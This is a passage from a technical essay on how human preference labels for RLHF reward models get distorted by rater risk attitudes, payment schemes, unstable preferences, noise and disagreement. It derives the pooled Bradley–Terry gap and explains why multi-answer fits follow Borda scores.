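When raters can click "unsure", their responses depend on their attitude to risk as well as their beliefs. Suppose a correct pick earns 10 cents, a wrong pick earns nothing and "unsure" earns 7 cents. A risk-neutral rater picks A when more than 70% sure that it is correct. If a rater's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, the threshold rises to about 84%. So if both raters are 80% sure of A, the risk-neutral rater picks it and the more cautious one clicks "unsure". If developers then discard the "unsure" responses, cautious raters have less influence than others who hold the same beliefs.

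The answers themselves can also be risky. In the earlier example, the rater valued the answer naming Ramaphosa at 10 if right and 0 if wrong, and the link to the government's website at 6. Even when paid a flat fee, a risk-neutral rater picks the answer naming Ramaphosa only if the probability p that it is right is above 0.6, and a rater with square-root utility picks it only if p is above 0.77.

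If a share s of raters picks the bold answer at a threshold t, the mean belief lies between s × t and s + (1 − s) × t. When s is 0.7, the range is 0.42 to 0.88 for the risk-neutral raters and 0.54 to 0.93 for the cautious ones. A developer who doesn't know how cautious the raters are has to allow for both ranges.

### Paying for probabilities

As Manski suggested, developers could ask for p itself and pay raters by a scoring rule. The best-known is the quadratic rule, which the football contest also used. If a rater reports a probability q that A is correct, one version pays $10 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if A is correct and $10 × (1 − q²) if it isn't. The rater's expected payment is highest when p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which simplifies to q = p, so a risk-neutral rater does best by reporting p.

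A risk-averse rater does better by reporting a probability closer to one half than the one they believe. The table shows that a rater who is 80% sure and has square-root satisfaction does best by reporting 0.74.

| | Report 0.80 | Report 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if A is correct | $9.60 | $9.32 |
| Payment if A is wrong | $3.60 | $4.52 |
| Average payment | $8.40 | $8.36 |
| Average satisfaction (square root of dollars) | 2.858 | 2.868 |

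The rater gives up four cents on average for a much better result if A is wrong. A developer who sees 0.74 can't tell whether it came from a cautious rater who believes 0.80 or from a risk-neutral one who believes 0.74.

One remedy is to measure each person's shading and undo it. People first report on events whose probabilities are known. If someone reports 0.74 whenever the true chance is 0.80, the researcher later reads that person's 0.74 as 0.80. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) proposed such a correction in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, and Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) extended it in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* to theories in which people don't weigh outcomes by their probabilities alone. The 93 people in the 2009 experiment reported exactly one half 15.3% of the time, although it was correct only 5% of the time. If someone gives that same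 answer for a range of beliefs, no correction can recover which belief they held.

Another remedy is to give raters a better chance of winning a prize when their reports are more accurate. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, award a fixed prize if the error in a report is smaller than a randomly drawn number. Sandroni and Shmaya describe the same principle using two possible rewards, where a more accurate report improves the odds of getting the larger one. With only two possible outcomes, everyone should want the highest chance of the better one, whatever their attitude to risk.

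Showing people these incentives can make their reports worse. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the chance that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them how likely red was. The instructions told everyone that an honest report gave the best chance of an $8 prize. One group also saw the exact chances of winning attached to each report. When the true probability was not one half, this group misreported it 52.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% in a group that did not see those chances. More than half of the false reports in the group that saw them lay between the truth and one half.

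The chances of winning explain why students were tempted to report closer to one half. If red is 80% likely, an honest report wins with a 96% chance if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. A report of 0.7 lowers the first chance to 91% and raises the second to 51%, while the overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%. Students' attitudes to risk, which Danz and colleagues measured separately, did not predict who misreported. When students had a calculator that worked out the overall chance, they no longer tended to report closer to one half, but they still misreported 39.8% of the time.

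In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the bias towards the centre. They used the original data, so their report supports the analysis but adds no new participants.

The distortion can also hide differences between groups. When Danz and colleagues repeated an older study of gender and competition, they again found that men were more overconfident than women, but only when participants did not see the figures. Someone comparing raters' stated confidence could miss a real difference in the same way.

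Earlier studies generally found that well-designed incentives improved reports. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several complex payment schemes with simply asking people online, and found that the schemes did not always produce better data. It is probably best to tell raters that honesty pays and leave out the numbers.

### Pay for agreeing with other raters

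Scoring rules don't work for the goldfish poems, which have no correct answer, so a platform might instead pay raters for agreeing with one another.

Suppose a rater choosing between poems A and B earns a bonus if their pick matches that of another rater chosen at random. If they expect a share m of the other raters to pick A, their chance of a bonus is m if they pick A and 1 − m if they pick B. Neither chance depends on which poem they prefer. A rater who prefers A but expects 70% of the others to pick B raises their chance of a bonus from 30% to 70% by picking B. The same applies to a question of fact if a rater knows the right answer but expects most others to share a misconception.

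The resulting label is a rater's guess about what other raters will pick. On easy questions this may do little harm, because people who see that an answer is right usually expect others to see it too. On contested questions, raters will seem to agree more than they do. If they all expect the others to pick B, they can all pick B and collect the bonus for agreeing, even if each privately prefers A.

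Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by asking each person to give an answer and predict how others will answer, then rewarding answers that are more common than the group predicted. If raters predict that 20% will pick poem A and 30% do, A scores well even though more raters picked poem B. In Prelec's model, people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so those who hold a view expect it to be more common than the group predicts. Honest answers therefore have the highest expected score, even for someone who believes they are in the minority. The original method requires knowing people's attitude to risk, but Sandroni and Shmaya remove that requirement by again paying people in chances of a larger reward.

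### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Paying raters for honest answers helps only if they have an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels reflect no preference at all. They draw on survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

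Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for raters who had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the constructed preferences, a rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps finding it balanced one time and evasive the other. They attributed four more cases to carelessness or confusion about the task, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view.

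Every case was selected for being inconsistent, so these proportions do not measure how common non-attitudes are. The researchers also classified cases by judging whether anyone could have a stable preference about that kind of content, and they acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unclear. In the main analysis, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but in a robustness check with the same similarity cut-off, 55% of a much larger set were. All these figures come from scores on a scale, and raters may find it easier to choose between two answers.

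In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of these choices, the next page asked them to justify their pick but showed them the answer they had rejected. Workers did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

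This is good evidence that raters hold many of these preferences loosely, but it doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. The page showed only one answer, so workers had to remember the text to notice the swap. Some workers who didn't object still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Ordinary labelling also records the choice before any such swap could affect it.

One can sensibly train on unstable labels by treating a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A, with log-odds of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the rater is weighing real considerations differently from one occasion to the next, but they object that the same 75% could come from someone with no preference who responds to the order or wording of the options. Repeating the question in the same form would not separate the two cases, but changing the order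 or wording might.

### When errors average out

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) state in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that for individual errors to average out in a large pool, they must be independent of one another and average zero around a stable choice probability. Developers often cite this averaging when they reply that individual errors matter little.

Even random slips can fail the second part. Suppose a fraction e of labels flip at random, in either direction. A choice probability P then becomes

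½ + (1 − 2e) × (P − ½).

The pooled labels still favour the same answer as long as e, the fraction of labels that flip, is below one half, but by a smaller margin. If 20% of labels flip, a choice probability of 0.88 falls to 0.73, and the fitted reward gap falls from 2 to about 1. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 0.73 more precise.

Wu found the same pattern when training reward models on a public dataset with some of the labels flipped. Flipping 10% at random reduced the share of test pairs ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap was more sensitive, falling by half with 16% of labels flipped in a small model and 33% in a larger one. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more damage than flipping 30% at random. The usual defence therefore holds fairly well for which answer is preferred, provided the errors are random, but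 poorly for how strongly it is preferred.

Errors that lean in one direction are worse, because they don't average out. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a 100-point scale. They compared pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. For two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out, and the average scores were 48 and 49. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. More raters would not close that gap, because the wording shifted many of their scores in the same direction.

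Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters judged prompts to be less harmful, by 13 points on average, and conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. This result is less secure because they measure inconsistency by how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that rater's scores. A rater who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones can therefore look inconsistent, while one who scores every prompt on the theme near 100 looks consistent. They leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

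Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that a rater's temporary state could also push labels in one direction. After hours of distressing prompts, for example, raters might prefer answers that offer immediate comfort to those that move on to advice. If a fraction f of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of picking the comforting answer by δ, the pooled probability of choosing it rises by f × δ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap rises from zero to 0.12. Training can magnify this gap so that, with a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the ideal trained model's odds of giving the comforting answer would more than triple.

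Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that a rater's preference for comforting answers will grow with exposure to distressing material. Their argument is conceptual, and the numbers are only illustrations. They have no direct evidence that raters who compare answers change in this way, and most reports of psychological strain come from content moderation and safety labelling. Testing the prediction would require companies' private records of what each rater had seen.

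Shared working conditions would make such a shift harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgements of any two raters in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. Under a standard formula for clustered samples, the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes any estimate of the shift much less precise, though it does not change the average shift.

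## The pooled score for one pair of answers

Suppose raters are honest, have settled preferences and don't influence one another. Their labels will still conflict, because they want different things and sometimes pick the answer they like less. The reward model has to combine those labels into one reward gap, the pooled gap. A few lines of algebra give the value that the pooled gap for a single pair approaches as labels accumulate.

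### The log-odds of the average

Let P be the share of labels that favour answer A. A reward model that gives the pair a gap of g implies that raters pick A with probability σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Its average loss on the pair is

−P × log σ(g) − (1 − P) × log(1 − σ(g)).

The slope of this loss with respect to g is σ(g) − P. Raising the gap lowers the loss while σ(g) is below P and increases it afterwards, so training settles where σ(g) = P. Solving for g gives

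pooled gap = log(P/(1 − P)).

With many labels from randomly drawn raters, P approaches the average of the raters' individual choice probabilities. The pooled gap is the log-odds of that average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes a mixed population's choices by the same average, taken over user types that each have their own reward function.

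Each rater's log-odds are β × gap, so their average is the mean of β × gap. This differs from the pooled result because the curve that turns gaps into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Bierlaire gives transport planners a similar warning in *Aggregation and forecasting*. The average price of energy is enough to work out average consumption in a linear model, but not in a model of choices.

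Take the two goldfish poems again. Thirty per cent of raters prefer A with a gap of +4, 70% prefer B with a gap of −1, and everyone has a β of 1. Raters in the minority pick A with probability 0.982, and raters in the majority pick it with probability 0.269. So

P = 0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.483

pooled gap = log(0.483/0.517) = −0.07.

The reward model scores B slightly higher than A, although the average gap is +0.5 in favour of A. The pooled gap doesn't measure the size of the majority either. If every rater had voted for their favourite, the split would have been 30 to 70 and the gap −0.85.

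The pooled gap differs from the average gap here because the raters disagree. Shirali and colleagues approximate P by taking the probability that the average gap implies and adding a correction proportional to the variance of the raters' gaps, which is zero if all the gaps are the same. The correction moves the estimate towards one half, and can move it past one half. For the poems, the average gap alone implies a P of 0.62. The variance is 5.25, and the correction lowers the estimate to 0.47, close to the true 0.48.

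The reward model combines choice probabilities in a linear pool rather than a logarithmic one, then converts the pooled probability to log-odds.

### Between a weighted average and a head count

The result for the poems depends on how consistent the raters are. The table keeps their tastes fixed and varies only β, which is the same for every rater.

| β | Labels for A | Pooled gap | Mean of β × gap |
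|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.2% | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 52.9% | +0.11 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 48.3% | −0.07 | +0.50 |
| 10 | 30.0% | −0.85 | +5.00 |

Poem A leads until β reaches about 0.85, then B leads. A developer who trained raters to choose more carefully could therefore reverse the ranking without changing their opinions of the poems. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three answers in which changing the noise in the choices also swaps the top two.

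When β × gap is small for every rater, the curve is almost straight, so the pooled gap is close to the mean of β × gap. This is an average of the raters' reward gaps that gives consistent raters more weight. Suppose one careful rater with a β of 2 prefers A by 0.1, and two careless raters with a β of 0.5 prefer B by 0.1. Both the majority and the average gap favour B, but the mean of β × gap is (0.2 − 0.05 − 0.05)/3, or +0.03, so the pooled gap favours A. The extra weight may help on a question of fact if careful raters also know more, but in a choice between poems it gives some people's tastes more influence because they click more reliably.

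When β × gap is large, the choice probabilities are close to zero or one, so each rater adds one vote, however strongly they feel. If the poem A supporters' gap rose from 4 to 400, the average gap would rise from 0.5 to 119, but the pooled gap would move only from −0.07 to −0.05 and would still favour B. Risk-neutral traders with fixed budgets affect a market price in much the same way.

Real raters probably fall between these limits. In the small experiment described earlier, participants who repeated their comparisons picked the same side 68% of the time. If all the comparisons were equally hard and the second choice did not depend on memory of the first, that rate would mean participants picked their preferred answer 80% of the time. This corresponds to a β × gap of about 1.4, where the curve has begun to bend but is far from flat.

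On a question of fact, these limits match the previous section's results for vote shares. The pooled gap follows the mean belief when raters are equally noisy, and comes to depend only on how many raters favor each answer when they are very consistent.

### Raters who share a taste but not a consistency

Now suppose that everyone has the same reward gaps and only β differs. Treating disagreement as noise makes the most sense in this case. If A is the better answer, every rater with a positive β picks it more than half the time, so the average is also above one half and the pooled gap favours A. A larger true gap raises every rater's probability of choosing A, and so raises the pooled gap too. If developers assign raters to pairs at random, every pair gets the same mix of β values, so with enough labels the pooled gaps have the same order as the true gaps.

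The sizes of pooled gaps are less reliable. Suppose half the raters have a β of 2 and half have a β of 0.2. True gaps of 1, 2 and 4 then become pooled gaps of 0.92, 1.33 and 1.69, so a true gap four times as large produces a pooled gap less than twice as large. The raters with a β of 2 are already almost unanimous at a true gap of 2, and any further increase in the pooled gap comes mainly from the other half. If some raters click at random, the pooled gap also has an upper limit. With 10% of such raters, at most 95% of labels can favour the better answer, so the pooled gap can't exceed 2.94.

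Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to get the order right, because its purpose is to identify the better answer. This is a good defence when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker when the developer trains a language model on the scores with a penalty λ for moving away from its starting point. The ideal solution then multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^(g/λ), where g is the gap between the two scores, so the size of the gap determines how far the model moves. With a λ of 1, the pooled gap of 1.69 multiplies the odds by about 5, whereas the true gap of 4 would multiply them by about 55.

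The gap sizes can be misleading when careful and careless raters see different pairs. A company might send programming questions to specialists and everyday questions to a general crowd. Suppose the specialists have a β of 2 and compare two answers with a true gap of 1. They pick the better one 88% of the time, and the pooled gap is 2. The crowd has a β of 0.5 and compares two answers with a true gap of 2. It picks the better one 73% of the time, and the pooled gap is 1. The reward model gets the winner right in both pairs, but it scores the specialists' pair as having twice the gap of the crowd's pair, when the true gap is half as large. If the two pairs shared an answer, the model could also put the other two answers in the wrong order.

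Developers who fit the standard model don't notice this, because they give every rater the same β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that earlier work on learning rewards usually left β out, which is the same as setting it to 1, or chose a fixed value by rule of thumb. In the paper's simulations, overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, because a learner that overestimates β takes people's mistakes as strong evidence about what they want. Other models, including several variants of Bradley–Terry described in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), estimate a separate β for each rater.

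The pooled order is guaranteed to be correct only if every rater's β is positive. Suppose 30% of raters misread the instructions and tend to pick the worse answer, with a β of −1, while the other 70% are careless but well-meaning, with a β of 0.2. At a true gap of 1, only 47% of labels favour the better answer, so the pooled gap has the wrong sign. At a true gap of 10, 62% favour it. When the gap is small, the raters who misread the instructions prevail because their greater consistency outweighs their smaller number. When it is large, the result is closer to a majority vote, so the larger group prevails.

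### Why taste and consistency are hard to tell apart

The examples so far assume that we know which raters differ in taste and which in consistency, but a developer with a pool of anonymous labels knows neither. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such labels show only the overall split between the two answers. An even split could come from raters who all waver, from two equal groups that never change their minds, or from people who have no preference but have to pick one. A developer might average the labels in the first case, offer different answers to different users in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

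Asking the same raters again would help separate wavering from lasting disagreement. In the poem example, two randomly drawn raters pick different poems 50% of the time, but one rater who answers twice picks different poems only 29% of the time. If everyone had the same slight preference for B, both figures would be 50%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the two rates is half the variance due to lasting differences among raters, when picking A counts as +1 and B as −1. An "unsure" button would show how many people have no preference.

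The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's preference. Raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. The paper's experiments are simulations with 512 anonymous labels per question. Even perfect repeat data would give only each rater's choice probability, which still combines β with the size of the rater's gap.

Economists who study consumer choice have tried to go further by watching each person make many different choices. In their models, a person gives a weight to each feature of an option. Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1. With weights of 1 and 2 instead, the rater would trade accuracy against brevity at a different rate, which we could reasonably call a different taste. With weights of 4 and 2, the rater would make the same trade-offs but choose more predictably. This could mean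 that the rater is more consistent or cares twice as much about both features.

In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) examined ten sets of survey choices, on subjects from medical procedures to pizza delivery, to see how common it is for all of a person's weights to be high or low together. Models that allowed for this pattern fitted best in all ten, by the two statistical criteria that proved most reliable in the paper's simulations. The pattern seemed to matter more for medical procedures and mobile phones than for pizza, holidays and charge cards. Their preliminary hypothesis is that it is stronger when the options are complex. If so, raters might differ more in apparent consistency when they compare long technical answers than when they compare short ones.

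A better fit shows that the pattern exists but not what causes it. Fiebig and colleagues themselves say that differences in how randomly people choose can't be distinguished from weights that rise and fall in proportion. Hess and Rose add that a model with correlated weights already allows for differences in consistency, even without a separate term for them.

*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) illustrates the problem with people buying household appliances. Some buyers respond strongly to both rebates and cheap loans, which makes the weights on the two rise together. Others dislike debt, so they want rebates and avoid loans, which makes one weight rise as the other falls. Differences in how consistently buyers choose would also make the weights rise together. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.3 between the weights can't tell from the data how much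 of it comes from each cause.

Hess and Train also explain that a consistent person's choices can seem random to a researcher whose model leaves out the things those choices depend on. A rater who always picks the poem with fewer adjectives is consistent, but a model that doesn't track adjectives would give that rater a low β. Taste and consistency are therefore hard to separate even in principle, because what counts as noise depends on what the model can represent.

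Hess and Rose allow two partial exceptions. Researchers can link consistency to something they have measured about the person or the task, or they can collect a second kind of data. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) take the first approach in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assuming that everyone shares one reward function and that consistency depends on information about the rater, such as age. They still have to fix part of the formula for consistency in advance, because otherwise consistency could not be separated from the rewards using the labels. If older and younger raters want different things, such a model may record some of that difference as a difference in consistency.

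Suppose specialists' labels produce gaps twice as large as the general crowd's. Average utility should give the specialists' preferences more influence if they care twice as much about the answers, but not if they are only more careful. The pooled gap is the same in both cases, so it may not reflect average utility.

### Pairs that split the raters

According to the algebra, the pooled gap should be smaller for a pair that splits raters than for one they agree on, which researchers can test. If four raters divide three to one, the implied gap is log 3, or about 1.1, and if they split evenly, it is zero. When all four agree, no finite gap fits their votes exactly, though in practice training stops before the gap grows very far.

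Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Diverging Preferences*, using individual raters' judgements from two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether one answer was slightly better, significantly better or tied with the other. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. Its original public release left out examples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues used the full set.

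A pair counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% of the sampled pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one example, raters compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Prompts with several valid interpretations were a cause in 20% and 22% of pairs, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Errors and made-up facts, which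 raters could in principle check, were a cause in 14% and 24%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their examples make this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters for their reasons. They also don't report asking raters the same questions again, and some raters who seemed to prefer short answers might have picked the long one on another day. When three of the researchers categorised another 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed with one another only moderately. The study gives good evidence that split votes often concern style or interpretation, but weaker evidence that each side's preference is stable.

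For the main experiment, they trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. They trained one version on a single majority label per pair and another on every rater's label. They checked whether small gaps identified the diverging pairs among 500 held-out examples from each dataset. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two larger public reward models, tested only on MultiPref, scored 0.40 and 0.49. On the whole, then, diverging pairs had gaps at least as large as agreed pairs did.

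A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores came somewhat closer to the prediction. With combined ratings, its average gap was 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed and 1.22 on pairs where they diverged. But the gap was 1.34 on pairs where raters had strong and opposite preferences. Those pairs should have had the smallest gaps if the model had balanced the two sides.

### Why the models miss the disagreement

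Majority labels are part of the explanation, because they turn a three-to-one vote into the same training example as a unanimous one. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, recommend using the share of raters who preferred each answer instead, which keeps the information about dissent. But a Bradley–Terry model can still represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two answers' scores, so a small gap could mean either that the raters are divided or that they all find the answers about equally good.

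Majority voting can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on every label were no better at finding diverging pairs. They became less decisive about pairs in general, not just diverging ones. The average probability that the model gave to its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on MultiPref pairs where no one rejected the majority's choice, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most raters called a tie.

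Three to five raters are also too few to show reliably whether a population agrees. Leaving ties aside, suppose 70% of all potential raters prefer A. Four randomly chosen raters will be unanimous about a quarter of the time. If 90% prefer A, at least one of the four will dissent about a third of the time. A larger group would probably split on some of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues counted as agreed, and be nearly unanimous on some they counted as diverging. This would make the two kinds of pair harder to tell apart even for a perfect reward model, but it doesn't explain scores below 0.5.

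The third and perhaps most important reason is that reward models don't estimate each pair separately. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with public leaderboards, where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each on average. In reward modelling, raters typically compare each answer with another only once. The model has to score answers, including those to prompts no rater has seen, from features of their text.

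The derivation at the start of this section gives every pair its own gap. If the model can't distinguish two kinds of pair, it gives them the same gap, which is the log-odds of the choice probability averaged over both raters and pairs. Suppose a model's only input is which answer is longer. In half the pairs 95% of raters prefer the longer answer, and in the other half 55% do. The separate gaps would be 2.94 and 0.20, but the average share is 75%, so the model gives every pair a gap of 1.1. The raters' disagreement has affected the score, but the gaps don't show which pairs caused it.

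To do better, a model has to recognise from the text that an answer is likely to divide people, and some evidence suggests this is possible. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict how raters' scores would be distributed from 1 to 5. It identified diverging HelpSteer2 pairs with a score of 0.65, which is modest but clearly better than the standard models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that also predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. Using the HelpSteer2 ratings with the disagreements included, the paper reports that the model's predictions have several peaks more often when raters disagree more. It also reports that people's ratings often form clusters or opposing camps instead of varying slightly around an average. This kind of disagreement makes the pooled gap differ most from the average gap.

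These newer results support the idea that standard models lose usable information, but they don't directly retest whether Bradley–Terry gaps shrink on split pairs. Zhang and colleagues' reward models are also small and old by current standards. A larger model with more labels per pair might come closer to the theoretical result.

Predicting a spread as well as a score brings back the problem of units, because preference labels can't determine their shared scale. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding judgements of whether each answer passes a low and a high threshold of quality, which together determine both the average and the spread. In their experiments, however, these judgements came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the unit did not come from the human raters.

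## How scores for many answers become a Borda ranking

The reward model can match the pooled choice probability exactly when raters compare only two answers. With three or more, it may be unable to match all the choice probabilities at once, because it gives each answer a single score and uses that score in every comparison.

Suppose a third of raters rank three poems in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses the same probabilities to show why no set of scores can fit them. Each two-thirds majority requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps would add up to 2.08. But going from A to B to C and back to A ends at the starting score, so the gaps must add up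 to zero. The best fit gives all three poems the same score, which is wrong for every pair but matches each poem's overall win rate of one half.

### Why the fit follows overall win rates

Suppose the two answers in each comparison are independent draws from the comparison distribution, in which answer z has frequency D(z). An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn competitor:

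Borda(y) = sum over z of D(z) × P(y over z).

If an answer meets itself, the result counts as a tie, worth one half.

Now suppose that labels are unlimited and that the reward model is unrestricted, meaning that it can give each answer any score. For a single pair, the slope of the loss was σ(gap) − P. For many answers, the slope with respect to r(y) is proportional to the same difference, averaged over y's competitors:

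sum over z of D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)].

At the best fit this slope is zero for every answer, so

Borda(y) = sum over z of D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises as r(y) rises. So one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score. The proof assumes that the fitted scores are finite, which they aren't if one answer wins every comparison. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite, and it leaves the order unchanged when all pairs are equally common.

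Likewise, if every player in a tournament meets every other equally often, ranking the players by fitted strength gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. Halpern and colleagues trace this result to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and Anderson and others stated it in 2009 in nearly the form above. Borda's voting rule, named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman, gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower.

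*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to human feedback with hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the rater's identity and, if a developer later mixes both kinds of label, whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the less harmful answer.

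Shirali and colleagues show that, with enough data, DPO also ranks answers by Borda score when each answer is measured by the ratio of the trained model's probability of giving it to the starting model's. The same holds for a language model trained to the ideal solution on the reward scores. The answer with the highest Borda score gets the largest proportional increase in probability, but it may still be rare if the starting model almost never gave it.

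### How strong preferences are compressed

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference between Borda score and average utility with summaries of three lengths. A third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Everyone has a β of 1, and all lengths are equally common. The table gives the value each group places on each length and, in brackets, the chance that a rater in the group prefers that length to a randomly picked one of the other two. The chances leave out comparisons of a length with itself, which doesn't affect the ranking because all lengths are equally common.

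| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who like long summaries | 0 (0.14) | 1 (0.39) | 4 (0.97) |
| Raters who like short summaries | 4 (0.97) | 1 (0.39) | 0 (0.14) |
| Raters who like medium summaries | 0 (0.38) | 1 (0.73) | 0 (0.38) |
| All raters | 1.33 (0.498) | 1.00 (0.503) | 1.33 (0.498) |

Short and long summaries have an average utility of 4/3, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score, so the reward model will score them highest.

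The reason is that the Borda score averages the numbers in brackets. As with a single pair, the curve that turns a rater's values into these chances is S-shaped, so it compresses extreme values. However highly the first group valued long summaries, its chance of preferring them could rise only from 0.97 to 1. (Even that would put long summaries first here, because the three totals are so close.)

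The limits for small and large β carry over from a single pair to many answers. When β is small, a rater contributes about

½ + β/4 × (value of this answer − average value of its competitors).

When β is small, the Borda score follows average utility, with each rater weighted by β. When β is very large, each rater contributes to an answer's score the share of competing answers they like less. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that this share follows an S-shaped curve as the rater's utility for the answer rises, if the rater's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, with many middling answers and few extreme ones.

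In the summary example, medium's fitted lead over the other two is only 0.013, which would hardly affect a trained language model unless λ were very small. The lead also depends on β. If β were 0.95 instead of 1, medium would come last, but if β were 3, its Borda score would be 0.64 and its lead would be substantial. So in this example, more careful raters would push the ranking further from average utility.

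Whether compression is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. A few need the information badly. Compression shrinks their strong preference, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

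### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda order sometimes matches the order of average utility. The value a randomly drawn rater gives an answer differs from the answer's average value by some amount. If these differences are independent from one answer to the next and have the same distribution for every answer, the two orders agree. The proof excludes some odd distributions but covers ordinary ones such as the bell curve.

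To see why, suppose A has a higher average value than B. Since their deviations have the same distribution, A is at least as likely as B to beat any third answer. A also beats B more than half the time, so its Borda score is higher.

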